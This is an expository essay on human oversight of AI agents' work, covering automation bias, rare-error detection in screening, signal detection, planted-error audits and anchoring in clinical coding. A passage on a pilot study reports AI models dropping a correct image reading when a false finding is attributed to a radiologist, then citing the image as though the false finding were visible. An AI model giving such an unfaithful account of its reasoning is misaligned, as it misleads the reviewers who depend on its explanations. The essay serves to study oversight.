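Suppose an agent miscodes 1% of postings, a reviewer who opens the invoice recognises 40% of the errors, and opening it costs $2 of the reviewer's time. If an uncorrected error in a small purchase costs $50, the expected benefit of a check is 0.01 × 0.4 × $50, or 20 cents, so the reviewer is right to move on. For a large machine purchase where an uncorrected error costs $10,000, the expected benefit is $40, so the reviewer should open the invoice.

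This defence could excuse some of the omission errors by students using the aid in the flight task, because watching gauges took attention away from the joystick. But they were no better at keeping the circle on the target than the students without the aid, so any attention they saved didn't visibly improve their tracking. The defence is weaker still for commission errors, because the aid had told them which gauge or map to consult. That gauge or map was on the same screen, and they knew it was always accurate.

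*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a philosophical article, makes a similar distinction. People show weak automation bias when they follow the system without checking easily available contrary evidence, and strong automation bias when they follow it despite knowing of that evidence. The article compares the weak form to complacency and associates it with negligence.

A person who knows of contrary evidence can still be right to follow the machine if the machine's answer is stronger evidence. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is an 80% chance that a lump is malignant, or odds of four to one. An AI that is right 90% of the time, for malignant and benign lumps alike, calls it benign. The AI is nine times as likely to give that answer when a lump is benign as when it is malignant, so the odds of cancer fall to four to nine, or a 31% chance. The radiologist should now think the lump is more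 likely benign, but the risk of cancer is still far too high to send the patient home.

This calculation assumes that the radiologist and the AI reach their views independently. If the same shadow on the image misled both, their agreement adds little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* compared professional radiologists' judgments with this kind of calculation and found large differences. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own views and did not allow for the overlap between the two. Radiologists can therefore underuse an AI's answer in one case and be too reassured by its agreement in another.

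An accountant who reviews an agent's postings by accepting all of them catches no errors, so the organisation is paying for a worthless check. If the agent is 99% accurate, the books will be 99% accurate, possibly better than the accountant would have produced alone, so accepting every posting may still be a sensible way to make decisions. But relying on the agent's overall accuracy is a mistake when the reviewer has a specific reason to doubt a particular posting, such as an unfamiliar supplier or a document that the agent never opened.

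### Doctors who received wrong advice

Recent trials use language models in place of cockpit aids. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

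Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. For the single most likely diagnosis, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18 points. These averages cover all six cases, including the three where both groups received good advice. If the flawed advice affected only the cases that contained it, the losses on those cases would be about twice as large, at 28 and 37 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

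Radiologists lost far more accuracy in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale, next to ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience helped, but even very experienced readers rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was correct. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

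Supporting material can make wrong advice harder to resist. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians also judged whether the sources cited by the model supported its answer. They resisted 92% of its wrong recommendations when no source did, but only 35% when at least one did. They also adopted correct advice more often when it had a supporting citation (77% against 34%). The researchers did not assign supporting citations at random, so the wrong answers that had them may also have been more believable for other reasons.

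Explanations are not a reliable remedy either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

Another approach is for the system to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this limited the harm from wrong advice but also led clinicians to miss more conditions that patients had (false negatives). Perhaps some clinicians took a missing answer as reassurance, much as the students in the flight task took the absence of a message to mean that nothing was happening.

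### Where people with AI do better

The strongest evidence in favour of people working with AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening where an AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them detect suspicious areas.

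Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so AI did not raise the rate of false alarms.

The trial is weaker evidence about the cancers that AI-supported screening still misses. Interval cancers fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Together with the detection percentages, these rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Most of the improvement from 73.8% to 80.5% therefore comes from additional cancers found at screening rather than fewer cancers appearing later. By the trial's standard, the AI procedure was at least as safe as review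 by two radiologists, and it reduced radiologists' workload. But the 80.5% measures the combined performance of the AI and the radiologists, so it doesn't show what share of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught.

Not every system of this kind has helped. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites two studies of older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. In one, the share of cancers found by the six most discriminating readers was 14.5 percentage points lower with the software, while the share found by the least discriminating readers was 1.6 points higher. The other found lower accuracy with the software across a whole screening population. The Swedish trial therefore supports one AI system in one carefully designed procedure, and is poor evidence about human review in general.

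Some studies find that AI seldom misleads people. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that, in a randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6% of observations. The 0.6% is a share of all observations, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the AI had been wrong in, say, 5% of observations, the 0.6% would amount to 12% of its errors, which is fairly low but not negligible.

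*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias among pathologists in about 7% of cases, and a stronger tendency to reject any suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not it was correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a similar pattern outside medicine. When an AI contradicted people's initial answer to an identification task, 9.0% of the general public and 3.9% of cadets at the US Military Academy switched to a wrong answer, but rejecting correct advice was more common in both groups. Participants in both studies formed their own view before they saw the AI's, whereas a bookkeeper scrolling through posted entries has not.

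*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that many of the studies that found automation bias used paid online workers who had no knowledge of the task or stake in it. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker effects or none. This is a good reason to be cautious about the results from students in the flight simulator, but the pilots who shut down a healthy engine and the radiologists in the mammogram experiment were experts doing fairly realistic tasks.

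*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, helps to reconcile these results. It compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by about a quarter of a standard deviation, though it did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. So AI usually helped people, but when the AI was better alone, people often made its answers worse. When people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination tended to beat both, presumably because people could tell when to overrule the AI.

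The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's models, but newer trials show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. They did not do clearly better than the AI alone. As models improve, more reviewers will be checking systems that are more accurate than they are, and the meta-analysis found losses in that situation.

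### One grade, two labels

A reviewer might defer to any existing answer, whether a person or a machine produced it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested how much the label "AI" adds to this deference. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work already graded 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI had. The researchers had actually chosen the grade themselves, and it was always wrong. A list next to the work showed which of its five answers were correct, so any teacher could work out the fair grade. It was 8 in the version where the 5 was too harsh, and 2 in the version where it was too lenient.

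In the harsh version, a teacher who left the 5 in place would be three points from the fair grade. On average, teachers were 1.39 points away from it when they thought a colleague had graded the work and 1.59 points away when they thought an AI had. The 22% increase reported in the abstract is based on a difference of 0.30 points, adjusted for the teachers' subjects and counties. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or 14%.

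In the lenient version, the label made no statistically significant difference, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A test that combined both versions found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error. Perhaps teachers find strictness more believable in a machine. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect in the harsh version to perceptions of the AI's ability. That explanation is shaky, because teachers gave their opinions only after grading, and on average they rated the human grader as more able in both versions.

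With the correct and incorrect answers marked in front of them, teachers were still 1.39 points from the fair grade when they believed a colleague had given the 5. That gap is at least as important as the effect of the AI label, which added only 0.2 or 0.3 points. An experiment by Gaube and colleagues, summarised by Roy and colleagues, found no label effect. Wrong advice reduced clinicians' accuracy equally whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. Much of automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to an existing answer, in which case telling reviewers to be suspicious of AI would solve only part of the problem.

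### From advice to finished work

In almost all of these experiments, people receive advice before they decide. The physician still has to write down a diagnosis, and the pilot still has to shut down the engine. But in post-hoc review, the agent's answer stays in place if the reviewer does nothing.

The mechanism behind omission errors probably carries over well to reviewing what an agent has done. A reviewer who waits for the agent to flag a doubtful posting is in much the same position as a student who waits for a message about a gauge. The Greek teachers' task comes closest to reviewing finished work, since the grade was already there. But they could change it by typing another number, while reversing a ledger entry or recalling a published document takes much more work. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that this extra work would lead to fewer corrections, though it measured the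 effort of correcting a suggested label. Nobody in these studies had to undo an action that others had already relied on.

It is also an assumption that delay makes review worse, since none of the experiments compared the same people checking the same error before and after an action. A bookkeeper checking an entry a month later has forgotten some of the context, but is no longer handling another task at the same time, as people in the flight simulators were. The bookkeeper may also have new evidence, such as a complaint from the supplier.

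Agents can also make commission errors before a person reviews their work. Roy and colleagues had models read a medical image and give an answer, then gave them a false finding. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5, abandoned its correct answer in only one of 13 cases when the finding came from a software tool, but in 10 of 13 when the text attributed it to a radiologist. Its written reasons then usually cited the image, as though the false finding were visible there. This was a small pilot, and the finding attributed to a radiologist came in a different format from the tool's result, so the attribution may not explain the difference. The models' explanations almost never mentioned a conflict, which is the more worrying result for a reviewer.

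The effect sizes are the part of this evidence that transfers least to reviewing an agent's work, because the experimenters planted so many errors. The aid in the flight task failed on 12 of 100 events, the mammogram suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and the flawed advice in Pakistan was wrong in three of six. An agent might miscode only one posting in a hundred, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

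## Baggage screening: why rare errors are missed more often

Because real weapons are so rare in luggage, psychologists use artificial bags to study how people search for them. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed people pictures somewhat like airport X-rays and asked them to decide, with no time limit, whether each one contained a target. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that these participants missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

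In what is called the prevalence effect, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. If this effect also holds for people reviewing an agent's work, a reviewer's detection rate would fall as the agent made fewer errors, even if the reviewer stayed just as skilled and conscientious.

### Mistakes that people can take back

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often noticed the target a moment too late, after pressing the "absent" key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Half of the participants could press an extra key to reverse their answer to the previous picture.

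| Pictures containing a tool | Missed, no extra key | Missed with the key, before corrections | Missed with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People without the key also slowed down just after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them about the miss, so some of them had probably realised. Fleck and Mitroff go too far in concluding that prevalence doesn't affect the error rate when people can correct themselves. Misses in that group still rose from 4% to 10%, and with only ten people, a real increase could easily fail to reach statistical significance. But the result supports a simple improvement to review software: letting a bookkeeper who has just clicked past an entry go straight back to it.

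Many misses are not slips of this kind. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which making people wait before answering did not eliminate the effect. The researchers also tracked the eyes of 32 students searching for two letters, each present in 10% of pictures. In the ordinary version of the task, the students missed 32% of the letters. In 17.8% of the pictures that contained a letter, they missed it without looking directly at it. More than half of the misses therefore happened because the search ended too early or went to the wrong places, and a correction key would probably have prevented few of those.

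### The same cancers, rare and common

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty key presses would matter much in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image. They also cited a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues that found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested the effect of prevalence in a working clinic.

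Over nine months, researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, knowing they were in a study, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

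The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Radiologists in the laboratory could call a doubtful shadow suspicious without sending a real woman for more tests, which may have made them more willing to do so. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. They could not have run the ideal experiment, with high prevalence in the clinic, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer. Their result is still the best evidence here that the effect persists when experts do their real job without rushing.

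### How a threshold moves

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell errors from sound items from how much suspicion they need before they query an item. Suppose each item gives a reviewer an impression of wrongness, which may be weak or strong. The impressions from sound items form a bell curve, and those from errors form another, with an average two standard deviations higher. The reviewer queries every item whose impression is above some threshold.

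A neutral threshold lies halfway between the two averages. The reviewer then queries 84% of the errors (the hit rate) and 16% of the sound items (the false-alarm rate). If the reviewer becomes readier to call things fine, the threshold moves up. Moving it by one standard deviation puts it at the average for errors, which gives 50% hits and 2% false alarms. The reviewer finds far fewer errors but can tell the two kinds of item apart just as well as before. The usual measure of that ability is

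d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 84% becomes 1, 50% becomes 0, 16% becomes −1 and 2% becomes roughly −2. At the neutral threshold d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2, and at the higher threshold it is 0 − (−2), which is also 2.

A higher threshold can be sensible when errors are rare. Among 1,000 items with ten errors, the neutral threshold yields about eight hits and 157 false alarms, and the higher one yields five hits and 23 false alarms. Returning to the neutral threshold would add about 39 false alarms for each extra error found. In Theodoro and Theodoro's Brazilian example, missing a R$40,000 error cost as much as 42 false alarms, so the neutral threshold would be only slightly cheaper for errors of that size.

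Research on airport screeners mostly fits this account. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that both hits and false alarms fall when targets become rare. People also look at fewer objects in each image before they stop searching, so they gather less evidence in addition to requiring more before they report a target.

A change in threshold only partly explains the mammogram results. In the laboratory, the radiologists found 88% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy cases. In the clinic, they found 70% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases. If only the threshold had differed, false alarms should have fallen to about 10%. With just 50 healthy cases, the gap could be due to chance, or the radiologists may have told healthy and cancerous images apart less well in the clinic.

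### Tiredness over a long watch

Attention can also decline during a long session, whether errors are rare or common. In laboratory vigilance tasks, where people wait for brief signals, performance often drops after about 15 minutes. If tiredness reduced d′ from 2 to 1 and the threshold stayed neutral, hits would fall from 84% to 69% and false alarms would rise from 16% to 31%. A higher threshold would instead lower both figures. An organisation that records false alarms as well as hits can get some idea of whether its reviewers are tired or have raised their threshold. This helps it choose a remedy, because a break may restore attention but won't make errors more common.

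European rules require airport screeners to stop inspecting X-rays after 20 minutes and rest or change tasks. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) studied 22 screeners at one airport who worked for up to an hour at a time over four months. The share of test threats they found fell during a session only when they had unusually many bags to inspect per minute, and they also sped up under that load. However, screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the study can't show what happens to people who must continue for the full hour.

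Buser and colleagues cite an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez that found a similar pattern. When screeners viewed more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. At a slower pace, it stayed stable. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, a simulation with professional screeners, detection did not decline over an hour, with or without breaks, although breaks reduced distress. For a reviewer of an agent's postings, the number of items per hour may therefore matter more than the length of the session.

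The effects of tiredness and rarity are hard to separate completely. People may save effort late in a session by working faster and raising fewer queries, which looks like a higher threshold for querying. Rarity can also cause boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare and common targets and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, reviewers may need engaging work more than reminders to be suspicious.

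### When the agent gets better

Suppose an agent posts 10,000 items a month and gets 200 of them wrong. The reviewer finds 60% of the errors, removing 120 and leaving 80. A better model then replaces the old one and makes only 50 errors a month. Because errors are now rarer, the reviewer finds only 30% of them, removing 15 and leaving 35. These figures are invented, but they show how the books can end up with fewer errors even though the reviewer catches a smaller share of them.

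The organisation is better off with 35 remaining errors than with 80. But if the review takes 200 hours a month, finding each error used to take an hour and 40 minutes and now takes more than 13 hours. The manager could also conclude that the agent makes an eighth as many errors as before, because the reviewers found 15 instead of 120, when it actually makes a quarter as many.

A better agent doesn't guarantee that fewer errors remain after review. If the new model had made 100 errors and the detection rate had dropped to 20%, 80 errors would have remained, the same number as before.

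Rarity alone might not halve a detection rate in this way. A better agent probably stops making the obvious mistakes first, so the remaining ones may also be harder to recognise. A particular kind of error can also be rare even when errors overall are not. Players of the game Airport Scanner found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A bookkeeper who regularly catches duplicate bills may still miss a cold room booked as a repair, because that error comes up only every few years.

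Once review finds only 15 errors a month, managers may want to drop it. Patrick Hall of George Washington University, quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, expects constant commercial pressure to do so, since paying reviewers adds to the cost of running agents. Dropping the review would raise the remaining errors from 35 to 50 a month. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage those 15 errors would do.

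### Planting errors on purpose

Many airports keep threats from becoming too rare by adding false ones. Their X-ray machines insert a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat and learn immediately whether the machine inserted it. This system, called threat image projection, also gives the airport a record of how many threats screeners found.

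Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of pictures. Adding 50 pictures that contained a T, each followed by feedback, helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary pictures without causing more false alarms. Other students then looked for either a T or an O. When only one of the letters was planted, they became no better at finding the other.

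In a later version, one letter made up 80% of the planted targets. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, which may explain why its detection improved more. Planting helped even without feedback, so it appears to work mainly by making the target seem more common.

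Other trials have been less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and that these bursts also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that had adopted threat image projection compared with airports that hadn't. This research is closer to real work than a letter search, but the airports may have differed in other ways.

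The case for using planted errors to measure performance is stronger. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners' results on these images predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past them. About 100 projected threats per screener were enough for a reasonably consistent score, provided that screeners missed more than 10% of them on average. With easier images, nearly everyone did well, so the scores were of little use for telling who was better.

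A score can rank reviewers correctly and still overstate how well all of them perform. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected threats from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lay in plain view on a small purse. They judged 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of those projected onto bags.

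Screeners at this airport found 88% of the projected threats, but Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that this probably overstates the share of real threats they would find. If screeners found 98% of the unrealistic images, they would have found about 83% of the realistic ones. The gap between the 88% figure and the rate for real threats could be much larger, because people hiding real weapons try to make them hard to find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, though not for the same airport or the same kind of threat.

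Banks have begun to hear similar proposals for AI. Leigh Coney of the consultancy WorkWise Solutions tells American Banker that companies could periodically inject errors into AI output, track whether reviewers notice them and share the results anonymously with the team. Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are, since high confidence with low accuracy would reveal a problem. Both ideas are sensible, but American Banker reports no trial of either.

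Suppose a bank tries this and plants 100 errors, 80 mistyped amounts and 20 wrong accounts. A reviewer who finds 95% of the first group and 30% of the second scores 82%. If the agent almost never mistypes an amount but sometimes chooses the wrong account, the reviewer catches closer to 30% of its actual errors. The reviewer might also learn from the planted errors to look at amounts, as the students learned to look for whichever letter the experimenters kept planting.

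Reporting a separate rate for each kind of error would avoid the misleading average, but those rates would be imprecise because each would be based on few errors. If a reviewer finds 6 of 20 planted account errors, the true rate could be from about 15% to 50%. The organisation's own past mistakes are a better source of realistic test errors, especially those that a reviewer approved and somebody discovered later. Evans and colleagues did something similar by including mammograms that radiologists had originally read as normal but in which the cancer was visible in hindsight. This still leaves out the mistakes that nobody has discovered, which are probably the most plausible.

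Planting errors in finished work also carries a risk that advice systems don't have. If the bank plants 150 errors in its live ledger and the reviewer finds 60% of them, the remaining 60 errors stay in the books until someone removes them. To avoid a similar problem, airports have screeners inspect the bag again without the false threat, and Evans and colleagues kept their fictitious patients out of the official records. A bank could plant errors in a copy of the ledger, as long as reviewers couldn't tell the copy from the original.

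### How far records resemble luggage

These experiments all used pictures, and most participants were students searching for letters or household objects. The closest parallel to reviewing an agent's work is probably the mammogram study, in which trained people judged complicated material at their own pace and seldom learned what they had missed. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image, unlike the brief signals of a vigilance task, stays in view until the reader moves on. A ledger entry also stays in view, so a reviewer's misses are more likely to come from moving on too soon than from a moment's inattention.

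The move to a higher threshold should carry over fairly well to reviewing an agent's work, since it is a general response to rare events and doesn't depend on eyesight. The habit of ending a search early should carry over too, and for a bookkeeper that would mean no longer opening invoices. The hasty key presses in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment seem less relevant to someone who spends a minute on each record, though a reviewer who clicks "approve" every three seconds may well make similar errors.

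As examples of a category become rare, people sometimes widen the category instead of missing the examples that remain. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts these two effects and examines whether feedback determines which one occurs. A reviewer who no longer finds serious errors might start to query harmless differences in wording. The agent would then appear to make as many errors as before, and the queries would take up time the reviewer needed for invoices.

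The largest difference is that a gun in a bag shows up in the X-ray image, even if other objects obscure it. Errors like the cold-room entry look just like correct entries, so the two bell curves coincide and d′ is zero. The hit rate then equals the false-alarm rate at any threshold, so to catch 84% of such errors the bookkeeper would have to query 84% of the correct entries too. Breaks and planted errors can't change this unless they also lead the bookkeeper to open the contractor's quotation, which would move the curves apart.

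## Labels and medical codes: judging after seeing the machine's answer

A hospital coder reads a patient's record and chooses codes for the diagnoses and treatments in it, largely so that an insurer or health service knows what to pay. This is classification, which means assigning a record, text or survey answer to a category from a fixed list. Unlike a bookkeeper who never opens the contractor's quotation, a coder checking an agent's codes usually has the evidence on the screen. But several categories may fit that evidence, so a code can fit and still be wrong.

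ICD-10-CM, the American system for coding diagnoses, has about 72,000 billable codes. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) compared two teams that had coded the same 110 outpatient notes. It measured agreement as the number of codes both teams chose divided by the number at least one team chose. For example, a coder who picks A, B and C and another who picks A, B and D agree on two codes out of four, or 50%. The two teams agreed on 73%. After independent clinical coders removed every code they considered indefensible, agreement rose only to 77%.

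For one patient with constipation, one team chose K59.09 ("other constipation") and the other chose K59.00 ("constipation, unspecified"). An auditor accepted both codes. Only one team recorded the patient's quadriplegia.

### Two codes for one knee

Other neighbouring codes are not interchangeable. For example, a doctor's note might begin "primary osteoarthritis, one knee" and say four paragraphs later that the right knee is normal and that the doctor injected a steroid into the left. An agent assigns M17.11, "unilateral primary osteoarthritis, right knee". A reviewer who compares that description with the first line of the note sees the same disease in one knee and approves the code. The note supports only M17.12, the code for the left knee.

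The trade site HCC Buddy's *In a coding study, AI hit 91.5% on CPT* reports that the models' most frequent error in one study involved the side of the body, and says checking this takes two seconds. The check is that quick only if the reviewer knows to make it. Software could also make it if the bill for the injection names the side.

The note itself may be wrong, because many doctors now let an AI scribe write it. *One note in three* (2026), which counts errors in notes from three such products, cites a company's preprint by Bergman and colleagues. Clinicians working without aids found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes, while the company's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians found at most about a quarter of the faulty notes, though a company selling such a tool has an interest in that comparison. If a scribe had written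 "right" for "left" throughout, the code would match the note perfectly, and the coder could discover the mistake only from the X-ray, the doctor or the patient.

### Anchoring and the reviewer's question

Anchoring is people's tendency to start from the first answer they see and adjust too little from it. Unlike automation bias, it can occur no matter who or what gave that answer, and even when people don't trust the source.

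A reviewer who sees M17.11 only has to decide whether it is acceptable. To accept it, they need only find that the code resembles the note, so they can stop reading at the first line. A coder starting from nothing has to choose the right category. Because the list has separate codes for the right knee, the left knee, both knees and an unspecified knee, the coder has to look for the side. A code also passes review more easily because any defensible category will do, including one the reviewer would never have chosen. The same applies to an account code that looks reasonable next to a supplier's name.

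Statisticians knew about this problem long before AI. They call a check "dependent verification" if the checker sees the first coder's answer, and "independent verification" if the checker codes the item without seeing it. The US National Center for Health Statistics was studying dependent verification of coded death records by 1980.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to AI, in the experiment where 2,784 people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took more effort. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves. People rejected 82% of the figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that conflicted with a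 definition printed at the bottom of the screen.

Deference to the AI can't be the whole explanation, because people who don't understand a rule will reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones. One table came with a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of people judged it correctly.

The extra effort of entering a correct value also led people to change fewer figures that were already right, and overall accuracy did not suffer. Where an agent is right 99% of the time, avoiding needless changes could matter more than catching a few extra errors. Neither a bonus for the most accurate participants nor starting with three wrong suggestions instead of three correct ones made a clear difference. People who had expressed more doubt about AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate. Because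 everyone saw a suggestion, the experiment can't show what they would have answered without one.

### What suggestions did to people's labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, did include a group without suggestions. They registered their plan in advance and hired 410 online workers. In the main part of the experiment, the workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccines. They could give each excerpt any number of 20 labels, such as "Getting back to normal", or none. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

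One group worked without help. A second saw a list of labels suggested by GPT-4, and a third saw the same list with a statement that it came from AI. A fourth got a form on which the software had already highlighted GPT-4's labels. The fourth group's task is the closest to post-hoc review, because the answer is there before the person starts.

People who saw GPT-4's suggestions chose 81% to 87% of the labels it had assigned, compared with 40% for people working without help. All five people agreed with GPT-4 on 8% of its labels when they worked without help, and on 38% when the software had highlighted them. Telling people that the list came from AI made little difference, much as the Greek teachers stayed close to a wrong grade even when they believed that a colleague had given it.

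The suggestions saved no time. People spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though people given suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. People given suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, with small to medium effects. On test questions with fairly clear answers, they did about as well as the group without help.

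People with suggestions took at least as long as those without, so it would be unfair to blame laziness for the change in their labels. GPT-4 may have suggested labels they would have overlooked, in which case some of the change was an improvement, but the excerpts have no agreed correct labels to check this against. The workers were not experts, and they often disagreed with one another even without suggestions. Still, their confidence rose as their answers moved towards the model's, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence of independent judgment.

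The change also affected the overall conclusions drawn from the labels. Without suggestions, "Basing decisions on data" applied to only four of the 200 excerpts and was the rarest motive for getting vaccinated. With the list of suggestions, it applied to 19 and tied for second most common. A health department that relied on the second count could design a different campaign, even though a reviewer might not object to any of the 19 labels.

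### Professional coders with AI

Professional coders know the rules better than online workers do. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (2025) reports a randomised trial by Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues with 15 nurses, coding experts and physicians from Norway and Sweden. Each participant coded ten long and ten short hospital summaries, one set with an AI tool and the other without. The tool suggested five to seven codes for each summary, and the coder had to choose from those.

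| Summaries | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Remaining error with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 62% | 67% | 33% |
| Short | 60% | 70% | 30% |

The improvements in accuracy were not statistically significant. The tool cut the median time for long summaries by about two minutes, or 46%, but did not clearly save time on short ones. These results are mildly encouraging because coders worked faster on long summaries with no sign of lower quality. But we can't calculate a detection rate from the remaining errors without knowing how many wrong suggestions the coders rejected. Coders choosing from a list of five to seven codes also have to compare alternatives, which someone reviewing an agent's single finished code does not.

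The 30% and 33% figures also depend on reference codes that one senior coder prepared, sometimes in discussion with a colleague. Shing and colleagues' two teams often differed, so some of these "errors" may be defensible choices. Coders working without AI also make many real mistakes. Chomutare and colleagues cite a Swedish review that found 22% of main diagnoses in hospital cancer care to be wrong.

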